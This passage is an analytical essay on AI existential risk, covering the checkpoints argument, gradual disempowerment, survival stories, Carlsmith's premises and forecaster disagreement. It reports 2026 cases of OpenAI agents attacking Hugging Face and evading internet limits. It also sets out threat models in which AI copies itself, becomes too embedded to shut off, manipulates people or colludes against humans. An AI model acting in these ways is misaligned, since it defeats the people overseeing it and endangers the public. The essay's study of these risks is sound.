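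In software, where AI has spread furthest, coding activity has grown more than the number of finished products. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. This is the kind of bottleneck Narayanan and Kapoor describe, because writing code is only part of making a program that people want. If we treat the 180% increase as a gain in coding speed, the 30% rise in releases is roughly consistent with coding taking a little over a third of the time needed for a release.

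All this is good evidence about today's AI but weak evidence about AGI. Both camps expected today's AI to spread gradually, so the fact that it does gives us little reason to favor either camp's prediction about strong AGI. By definition, strong AGI could also do the missing steps between code and a finished product.

AI's first large effects could also occur inside AI companies, where surveys of ordinary firms would miss them. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss a future in which AI companies make just enough products to keep investors interested and use their best systems mainly to build better ones. People outside these companies would notice little until the research was finished, and then a great deal might change at once. Cotra adds that although the most cautious profession might well be the last to be automated, the least cautious user could cause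 the first disaster. Narayanan thinks the scenario is unlikely because he expects AI to need practice outside the laboratory.

He said he would substantially change his mind if he saw AI systems inside these companies working at the level of a team leader, making purchasing decisions and moving large sums of money. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development in August 2026, which is a step in that direction, but leading a research task under supervision is much less than running a department.

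The AI Futures Project compares people who dismiss such possibilities with those who doubted in early March 2020 that Covid-19 would become a pandemic, because nobody had shown that it would spread in other countries as it had in Wuhan. The comparison is a fair warning against waiting for certainty, but epidemiologists already knew that viruses cross borders and could count the cases as they doubled. We have no similar way to measure how close strong AGI is.

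### Would people stop in time?

If AI's effects arrive in stages, people may be able to intervene between them. The psychologist Steven Pinker's answer to the threat of an all-powerful "Doomsday Computer" was "don't build one". In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, asked whether humans wouldn't notice that an AI was wiping them out and turn off the computers. Swoboda and colleagues turn such remarks into an argument with three premises:

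1. A superintelligence could threaten humanity only after the world had passed several checkpoints.
2. These include building it, giving up control of the resources it needs, fully automating the economy, giving it access to weapons of mass destruction, and failing to shut it down.
3. At every checkpoint, people have an opportunity to intervene.

The conclusion is that people can prevent the catastrophe by making the right decisions. Richards and colleagues, who supplied several of the checkpoints, add another checkpoint at the expansion of AI's infrastructure, because people have to build the data centres. They accept that an AI might manipulate people into building things for it, and suggest training people to recognise manipulation, as companies now train staff to recognise fraudulent emails.

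A long series of checkpoints gives much less protection if the same cause could make people fail at all of them. Suppose there were five, and people had an even chance of stopping the danger at each. If the checkpoints were independent, the chance of failing at all five would be only about 3%. But if the same commercial pressure or mistaken belief led people to ignore the first, it would probably lead them to ignore the rest, and the chance of failing at all five could be close to 50%.

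Swoboda and colleagues think that any checkpoint that comes after superintelligence is unpromising. Such a system could earn its own money on the financial markets and hack into a weapons facility. It would also expect people to try to turn it off, and could copy itself elsewhere or make itself so important to the power grid that shutting it down would do enormous damage. These replies are persuasive if the superintelligence already has the superpowers Bostrom described. If AI improves slowly and meets capable opponents, the later checkpoints regain much of their value.

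Swoboda and colleagues see more promise in deciding not to build a superintelligence at all, but this requires people to recognise the danger and then cooperate. New models sometimes gain abilities that nobody predicted, and tools for examining how a model works can produce explanations that are plausible but wrong. Experts would probably disagree about whether a particular model was dangerous, and companies that wanted to release it would have a reason to side with those who thought it was safe. When an open letter called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading laboratory joined. Swoboda and colleagues think this gives little reason to trust the laboratories to act responsibly when the stakes are higher.

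### What the pauses of 2026 showed

OpenAI did, however, pause some training in 2026. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported in August that, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company imposed a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. It also delayed its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August. In September, an agent in training got around limits on its internet access. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.

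Reuters then reported that OpenAI was shelving the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic also paused some work that summer. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company stopped outside tests of its models' hacking ability and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

These decisions are evidence for the checkpoints argument. The companies interrupted valuable work though no law or treaty required it, which is more than Swoboda and colleagues had reason to expect. The shelved release also fits Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that companies have business reasons to avoid selling AI they can't control, since customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions.

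Schmidt was right that people would notice, but the checkpoints worked late. The attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. That was soon enough for a break-in, but it might be too late if an AI used the week to copy itself to other computers.

Narayanan might see some benefit in such failures. In his conversation with Cotra, he said that we should assume every model can escape, and that defences will grow stronger if weak models test them first. If people prevented every small failure, the first escape they faced might involve a very powerful system. Cotra agrees that small early failures would help, but doubts that defenders could rely on friendly AI to catch hostile AI, because the systems might work together against people.

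The pauses were also short or left the company free to decide when to resume. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August and began to release Astra on 3 September, two days after saying it was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI restricted those abilities in the public version. A safeguard like this may be adequate, but the company that judged it also wanted to sell the model.

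Competition makes it harder for AI companies to pause development for long. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 in the same week in September that OpenAI's agent got past its restrictions. Anthropic had once promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company dropped that pledge in February 2026 and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. A company that pauses alone may not reduce the risk, but if every company reasons this way, none will pause while the race is close.

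So the record of 2026 supports a modest version of the checkpoints argument. Companies can stop for weeks after a visible failure, but they have not shown that they would stop for years, while rivals continued, over a danger that had not yet materialised.

### Could a gradual change be a catastrophe?

Narayanan and Kapoor think slow change offers protection because it gives people time to respond. Other researchers think slow change could itself lead to disaster. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that humanity could lose control of its future without an intelligence explosion or any AI trying to seize power.

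One argument starts from the fact that institutions serve people partly because they need them. A government needs people to pay taxes, fight in its army and run its offices, so it can't ignore them completely. A company needs workers, who can strike or resign. If AI did all this work better and more cheaply, governments and companies could manage without most people, who would lose much of their bargaining power. Each decision to replace someone might be sensible, and a manager who refused to make it would lose business to competitors who replaced their workers.

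Changes in one part of society could reinforce changes in another. Companies that grew rich from AI could lobby for laws that suited them. AI could also produce more and more of what people read and watch, and so influence how they vote. People might live comfortably for a long time while having less and less say over what happened. If they could never regain their influence, the loss would be an existential catastrophe.

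Cotra described to Narayanan a similar future, in which humans are "CEOs on paper" but have to let AI make every decision because their competitors do. He answered that we are definitely heading for that world, gradually over decades, but that he wasn't sure it was a safety risk. He compared it to the internet, which every company now depends on. The comparison isn't very reassuring, because the internet carries a company's messages without choosing its strategy. Narayanan also expects people to keep moving to whatever AI can't yet do. That would preserve their bargaining power as long as such work exists, but Kulveit and colleagues mainly address what happens when it runs out.

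One objection is that people don't need to work to have power. They could own the machines, tax them and vote on how to use the proceeds. Norway's government receives a lot of oil money, which could in theory let it ignore its citizens, yet the country is still a democracy. But many governments that depend on oil revenue are not democracies, and Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil. It also still needs its people to teach, nurse and serve in the army. Its example suggests that good institutions can survive one source of easy money, but they might not survive an economy that hardly needed people.

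It is also hard to show that the loss would be permanent. As long as people could vote and understood what was happening, they could reverse it, and honest AI advisers might help them see it coming. But there would be no obvious moment to act. OpenAI could halt a training run after a break-in, but nobody is in a position to stop thousands of companies from each replacing a few clerks.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes a *decisive* catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, from an *accumulative* one, in which many smaller harms gradually weaken society. The accumulative kind doesn't require AGI. AI might spread propaganda, make computer networks less secure, help governments spy on their citizens and put people out of work. None of these harms would end civilisation by itself, but together they might leave it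 so fragile that a shock it could once have survived would cause an irreversible collapse.

This account of how societies become vulnerable is plausible, but the claim that a collapse would be permanent needs much more support. Europe lost at least a third of its population to the Black Death and recovered. Predictions about AI's social effects also have a poor record. AI as Normal Technology notes that the widely expected manipulation of elections by AI had not happened by 2025, while the harm that flattering chatbots did to some people's mental health surprised most observers. We might therefore be worrying about the wrong risks and missing others.

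Existing AI can already cause many of the harms on Kasirzadeh's list. A proof that AGI is possible would therefore hardly change the probability of an accumulative catastrophe, which could happen even if AGI were impossible.

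## How proponents and critics weigh the two claims

Two people can both put the risk of catastrophe from AGI at 5% but disagree about how likely AGI is and how dangerous it would be. Suppose Ann thinks there is a 10% chance that anyone will ever build AGI, and a 50% chance of catastrophe if they do. Ben is certain that somebody will build AGI, but thinks there is only a 5% chance that it will cause a catastrophe. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 5% for each of them.

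If Ann and Ben both receive proof that somebody will build AGI, Ann's estimate of the risk rises to 50%, while Ben's stays at 5%. Each person's new estimate is their old one divided by the probability they had given to AGI. Someone who had been 90% sure of AGI would therefore raise their estimate by only about a ninth, unless they also learned something from the proof about what AGI would do.

Ann would react less strongly to a proof that people *can* build AGI, because they might choose not to. Suppose she had reached her 10% by giving AGI a 20% chance of being feasible and people a 50% chance of building it if it is. Learning that it is feasible would raise her estimate of the risk to 25%.

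### Who holds which view

Real people are harder to place than Ann and Ben, because few have published both probabilities. Yudkowsky and Soares are clearly pessimistic about consequences, since they called their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. But "it" refers to superintelligence rather than AGI, and the title leaves open whether anyone will build it.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes Bengio's 95% confidence interval for the arrival of superhuman intelligence as 5 to 20 years. His case for precaution requires only that the risk of catastrophe is too large to ignore, a much weaker claim than Yudkowsky and Soares's. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has written that his company is "confident we know how to build AGI", but we can't infer from this how dangerous he thinks it would be.

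The clearest examples of Ben's view are a group of sceptical forecasters in a study by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), who thought powerful AI very likely this century and an existential catastrophe very unlikely. Narayanan and Kapoor hold a similar view about the long run, since they expect AI to take over most cognitive tasks eventually, but gradually. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah may be somewhere in between. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, cite a 2019 conversation in which he put the chance of things going well by default at 90%. The remaining 10% covers all bad outcomes, including those that fall short of catastrophe.

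Landgrebe and Smith deny that anyone can build AGI, and van Rooij and colleagues deny that anyone can build it by machine learning in a realistic time. Neither argument includes an estimate of how likely catastrophe would be if that argument is wrong. Thorstad grants human-level AI for the sake of argument but doubts that an intelligence explosion would follow.

None of these people clearly holds Ann's view that AGI is unlikely but would probably be catastrophic. The view is consistent, since someone might agree with Penrose that a thinking machine would need unknown physics and also believe that nobody could control such a machine. But people have little reason to work out what AGI would do, or to write about their fear of it, unless they think it might arrive.

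Amadori and colleagues sort experts by the consequences they expect:

- The *dominance doctrine* is that whoever first develops superintelligence will gain overwhelming power over everyone else.
- The *extinction doctrine* is that people will lose control of superintelligence, which will probably kill or permanently disempower them.
- The *replacement doctrine* is that AI will take over much of our work without overturning the economic or political order.

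Believers in dominance and in extinction largely agree about how fast AI will advance. Both accept the linking premises that it will go well beyond human level and gain great power, but they disagree about whether its operators can keep it under control. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and thought that whoever controlled superintelligence might be able to seize power from everyone who lacked it. People who accept both AGI and superintelligence can therefore expect very different disasters. The dominance doctrine is not necessarily more hopeful, because a dictator who kept control of a superintelligence forever would still be an existential catastrophe.

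Amadori and colleagues say that the boundaries between the three doctrines are porous and that many experts hedge between them. The replacement doctrine is especially broad, since it includes both people who expect AI to do some of our jobs and people who expect it to do nearly all.

Some critics object to the attention that AGI receives, without giving a low figure for either probability. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct one such argument, according to which AI can threaten our existence only if people fail in some way, so we can reduce the danger by reducing the relevant human failings. We already have other reasons to do that, so there is little need to devote many resources to scenarios about superintelligence or AI takeover. Swoboda and colleagues regard this last step as open to debate, and it looks like the weakest. Failing to check whether a very capable AI is only pretending to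 share our goals would also be a human failing, but people are unlikely to work on it unless they take the scenario seriously.

### Four ways to survive

Cappelen and colleagues reduce the case for catastrophe to two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. If humanity survives, at least one of these premises is false. Cappelen and colleagues describe two ways for each premise to fail, which they call survival stories:

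- *Technical plateau*: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- *Cultural plateau*: humanity bans the research that would make it extremely powerful.
- *Alignment*: extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals prevent it from destroying us.
- *Oversight*: people can reliably detect and disable any AI that has the goal of destroying us.

"Extremely powerful" here means able to threaten humanity's survival, and the period is a few thousand years. Cappelen and colleagues also count it as a failure to survive if humanity nearly goes extinct or if people can no longer make meaningful choices about their lives.

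Their first premise claims more than that AGI is possible. A demonstration of AGI would be strong evidence against the technical plateau, although a slow, expensive AGI might still be unable to threaten anyone. It would not count against the other three survival stories, since people could still ban the dangerous versions, build ones with tolerable goals, or catch the ones that misbehave.

Cappelen and colleagues estimate the risk by multiplying the chances that each safeguard fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. The table shows their results for three imaginary people, each of whom gives every safeguard the same chance of working. The last column repeats the calculation assuming there is no chance of a technical plateau.

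| Chance that each safeguard works | Risk with all four safeguards | Risk without a technical plateau |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 6.25% | 12.5% |
| 10% | 65.6% | 72.9% |

Ruling out a technical plateau raises the optimist's estimate of the risk tenfold, but only to one in a thousand, and hardly changes the pessimist's. Their estimates remain almost as far apart as before because they still disagree about bans, goals and oversight.

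Cappelen and colleagues think a risk of at least 5% is hard to avoid. Someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance of saving us must still be 75% confident that alignment or oversight would save us otherwise, just to keep the risk down to 5%. They consider the optimist's 90% figures inappropriate, given the problems they find with each survival story.

They think bans are difficult because people don't agree that AI is an existential threat, because companies and governments expect to profit from it, and because a country that stops alone only lets its rivals go ahead. An accident might make a ban easier if it were big enough, if AI had clearly caused it, and if nobody could easily have prevented it by adjusting the system. AI clearly caused the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. But the attack was small, and OpenAI responded by strengthening its safeguards and pausing some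 training for weeks, which suggests it thought the problem could be fixed.

Cappelen and colleagues suggest that safety researchers should plan to use AI accidents to win support for a ban on further development. In their example, a safety system stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Because the city survives, nobody bans further development, and in 2040 a stronger AI gets past the safety system and destroys humanity. They don't conclude that we should allow every accident, since preventing one may hardly affect the chance of a ban.

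In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Kate Vredenburgh objects that regulators would be treating an accident's victims as a mere means if they kept the rules weak in the hope that the accident would lead to a ban. If regulators refuse to do this, she says, we have to rely on luck for an accident large enough to cause a ban but too small to destroy humanity.

Oversight has to keep working for a very long time. If the risk of a fatal failure were 0.1% a year, the chance of at least one within a thousand years would be about 63%. To keep that chance below 5%, people would have to reduce the annual risk to about 1 in 20,000. But if the annual risk started at 0.1% and halved every decade, because AI helped to make AI safer, the total risk would never exceed about 2%. Cappelen and colleagues reply that safety will sometimes fall behind as AI gains new abilities,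 and that over a long enough time these dangerous periods will add up to a high probability of destruction. Their argument is persuasive if AI keeps improving for thousands of years, but much less so if it levels off.

Vredenburgh also doubts that a technical plateau would make us safe. She uses Kasirzadeh's idea of an accumulative catastrophe, in which AI gradually weakens many parts of society until a shock brings them down. She compares this to a financial crisis in which decades of deregulation let banks hold less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so no visible problem prompted stricter rules before reserves fell below a tipping point. If AI makes society fragile in the same way, waiting for an accident before acting would be a poor plan. She suggests something like the stress tests that central banks now use to check whether banks could withstand a sudden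 shock.

Vredenburgh adds that people can agree about the risks and still disagree about whether to be cautious. Suppose each of a thousand decisions to release a slightly more advanced AI adds a 0.01% risk of catastrophe. Someone who considers the decisions one at a time will probably approve them all, because the benefits of each look large and the risk tiny. Someone who considers them together will see a risk of about 9.5%. She argues that the precautionary principle, under which we should avoid a sufficient chance of very serious harm, doesn't determine whether to assess the decisions separately or together.

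### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022, first circulated in 2021), Carlsmith divided a longer version of the argument into six premises and asked how likely it was that all six would be true by 2070. He gave each premise a probability, assuming that the earlier ones were true. His version relied less than Bostrom's on an intelligence explosion or on one AI overpowering all the others.

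| Premise | Carlsmith's 2021 estimate |
|---|---|
| People can build, at an affordable price, AI that makes plans, understands how power works and beats the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use such AI | 80% |
| It is much harder to build versions that don't seek power in unintended ways than versions that do but still look attractive to use | 40% |
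| Some of these systems seek power in ways that do great damage | 65% |
| This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers humanity | 40% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying Carlsmith's six figures gives about 5%. Proving the first premise would raise the total to about 8% if his other estimates stayed the same. Proving the second premise as well would raise it to just under 10%.

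So on Carlsmith's figures, going from "possibly feasible" to "certainly feasible" multiplies the risk by about one and a half. A very early demonstration might also raise the probabilities of some later premises, because AI that became feasible in 2026 would have more than forty years to go wrong before 2070, compared with one year for AI that became feasible in 2069. But a demonstration would settle the first premise only if the system could make long-term plans and understood how to gain power, and a system could meet many definitions of AGI without doing either.

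About a year later, Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%, according to *Power-Seeking AI and Existential Risk*, a summary of his report. Certainty about his first two premises, that people could and would build the AI, would have raised his original estimate only to slightly less than 10%. He must therefore have become more worried about what would happen after that, or about routes to catastrophe that his premises leave out.

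### Do long chains of premises understate the risk?

Sceptics sometimes treat the length of such a list as an argument. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy mention the claim that AI becomes an existential risk only if a whole series of "ifs" comes true, so that one failure would "negate the apocalypse". They answer that AI already does harm, and that even a harmless machine could lead to disaster in the wrong hands. They are describing a different route to catastrophe rather than defending the original series of steps.

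Other people complained that Carlsmith's method made the risk look too small. In the online discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, one commenter pointed out that a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070 means 95% confidence that there won't be one, and thought this far too confident. This objection is weak on its own, because it is usually reasonable to be 95% sure that something unprecedented won't happen in the next fifty years. The commenter needs an argument that AI is different.

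The way people fill in these lists is a more serious problem. Few of us like to say we are 99% sure of anything controversial, so we tend to give answers such as 80%, and six answers of 80% multiply to only 26%. Adding premises can lower the final probability even when we have learned nothing. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) includes a separate claim that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or in use. Adding this claim to Carlsmith's six premises at 80%, with nothing else changed, would lower his risk estimate from 5% to 4%.

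People may also forget to assume the earlier premises when they judge a later one. Someone estimating the probability of Carlsmith's fifth premise has to imagine a world in which AI has already sought power and done great damage. If they picture today's world instead, their estimate will probably be too low.

Carlsmith accepted that there were questions about this kind of bias, but did not think the answer was to stop splitting claims into parts, because if we consider only the conclusion, we may not notice how many things have to be true at once. He added an appendix that restated the argument with fewer premises, and in both positive and negative forms. He acknowledged that this left some worries unaddressed, including the possibility that the conclusion is true even though some premises are false.

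The forecaster Eli Lifland took the objection further in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. Instead of looking for ways to avoid a catastrophe, as readers of Carlsmith's list are led to do, Lifland would rather ask how we could reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. He thinks Carlsmith's framing may systematically lead readers to underestimate the risk, and says that Soares had a similar concern.

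The risk can look much higher or lower depending on whether we list the steps needed for catastrophe or the steps needed for safety. Suppose humanity has to do four things to become safe, such as working out how to give AI acceptable goals and getting every leading company to use the method. If we give each an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones succeed, the chance of managing all four is 41%, which leaves a 59% chance of failing.

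Lifland's framing also has a weakness, because humanity could fail to reach a permanently safe state without suffering a catastrophe. We have lived with nuclear weapons for about eighty years without reaching such a state. It makes sense to make the estimate both ways and look for the reason when the answers disagree. Demonstrating AGI can't replace these estimates, since it would settle only the first premise on the list.

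### Forecasters who agree about AGI

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) held a tournament in which experts and *superforecasters*, people with an exceptional record of predicting events, estimated the likelihood of various threats to humanity. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. FRI encouraged the two groups to persuade each other, but neither changed the other's estimates much.

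Some readers suspected that the superforecasters hadn't properly understood the case for concern, so FRI arranged a longer and more intensive discussion in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes how 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI spent eight weeks examining each other's arguments. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

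The participants also held video calls in pairs, in which each had to summarise the other's views. Before they started, the median sceptic put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.10%, and the median concerned participant put it at 25%. Afterwards the figures were 0.12% and 20%. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three did so because governments and the public had begun to take the danger more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Misunderstanding seems to explain little of the disagreement, since follow-up surveys found that each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

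The two groups agreed closely about AI's abilities. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant areas, and the median concerned participant gave 88%.

This is strong evidence that accepting AGI doesn't commit a thoughtful person to expecting catastrophe. If we treat each group's medians as one person's estimates and assume that only powerful AI could cause the catastrophe, proof that such AI was coming would raise the sceptic's figure from 0.12% to about 0.13% and the concerned participant's from 20% to about 23%, slightly widening the gap between them.

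Rosenberg and colleagues found four main sources of the remaining disagreement: how long AI would take to become far more capable than people, how often it would develop goals that could lead to our extinction, how hard it would be for AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These correspond closely to the four linking premises. Some sceptics also thought AI would need strong physical abilities to do so much harm, or that many tasks would still require people.

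The groups also had different general assumptions about the world. The sceptics tended to think that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants started from the idea that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives, as many large mammals did after humans reached their continents. They also trusted theoretical arguments with several steps more than the sceptics did, who doubted that such arguments were much use for forecasting.

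Part of the disagreement was about timing. Both groups also estimated the chance of a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population and a severe fall in human well-being. The median estimate that at least one of these would happen was 30% among sceptics and 40% among the concerned. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) emphasised this result because it shows that people who dismiss the danger this century may still expect it later. The median date given for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450 among sceptics and 2045 among the concerned.

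Widening the definition of disaster narrowed the gap between the groups less when the deadline was still 2100. The median sceptic gave a 1% chance that, by 2100, AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period, and the median concerned participant gave a 32% chance. So the groups weren't mainly disagreeing about whether a few people in remote places would survive.

### What would change their minds?

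Rosenberg and colleagues asked the participants to find *cruxes*, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates the most on average. The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas. General progress in AI's abilities and its near-term economic effects, which take up much of the public debate, did not seem to be strong cruxes.

One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Sceptics would worry more after such a finding, and concerned participants would worry less if years of progress went by without one. But Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would reduce a typical gap between the two sides only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

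They illustrate a fairly informative crux with a sceptic who puts the risk at 1% and thinks there is a one in five chance that the answer will be alarming. An alarming answer would raise the sceptic's estimate to about 3.4%, and a reassuring one would lower it to about 0.4%.

This supports the distinction between showing that AGI exists and showing how it behaves. The sceptics already expected powerful AI, so a working example would not surprise them much. They said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would affect their views. The Hugging Face attack is evidence of that kind, though breaking into a company's computers is easier for an AI than surviving every attempt to switch it off.

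The two groups were also looking for different evidence. The concerned participants' top cruxes tended to be about progress in alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and harmful power-seeking by AI. Evidence that reassured one group might therefore not reassure the other. Another highly informative crux for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. That may be reasonable, because a respected colleague who changes position has probably learned something. But it also means that the forecasts within a group aren't independent, so agreement among its members is weaker evidence than it looks.

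### How much weight the numbers can bear

FRI chose the 22 participants because they disagreed strongly, so their medians don't show what experts in general believe. Estimates also varied widely within each group. At the end of the study, they ranged from 2.4% to 55% among the concerned participants and from 0.0001% to 2% among the sceptics, so the highest estimate from a sceptic was close to the lowest from a concerned participant.

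The study's definition of existential catastrophe was narrow, too. Apart from extinction, it covered only a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. A permanent dictatorship over eight billion people would not count. Someone who feared such a dictatorship more than extinction could give a low estimate and still think AGI very dangerous.

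Most of the evidence that superforecasters forecast well comes from political questions that resolve within two years. Nobody knows how well the skill carries over to questions about 2100. Superforecasters have also underestimated AI progress. In the 2022 tournament, they expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in 2025. The superforecasters were further off than the experts, but that doesn't show which group is right about how likely catastrophe is if AGI is developed.

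FRI has since asked a larger panel when it expects AGI. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median estimate of an 80% chance that most of the panel's experts will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If AGI arrives by then, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. To count as AGI, an AI has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. These answers help to estimate how likely AGI is. Ann would find them alarming, but Ben could accept them all without changing his estimate of the risk.

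Forecasts on the website Metaculus show how easily people confuse different questions. *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception* (Mandel, 2023) reports that the median forecast probability of AI matching human intelligence by 2040 rose from 60% in November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, to 92% in July 2023. But the test was fairly easy, because the AI only had to beat two out of three graduate students in a two-hour exam.

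Mandel also reports that forecasters gave a 41% chance that AI would be the cause if a global catastrophe occurred. This is different from a 41% chance of catastrophe if somebody builds AGI. For example, if the chance of a global catastrophe were 2%, and AI would be responsible in 41% of cases, the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI would be about 0.8%. If AGI were certain to arrive, 0.8% would also be the chance that it will cause one.
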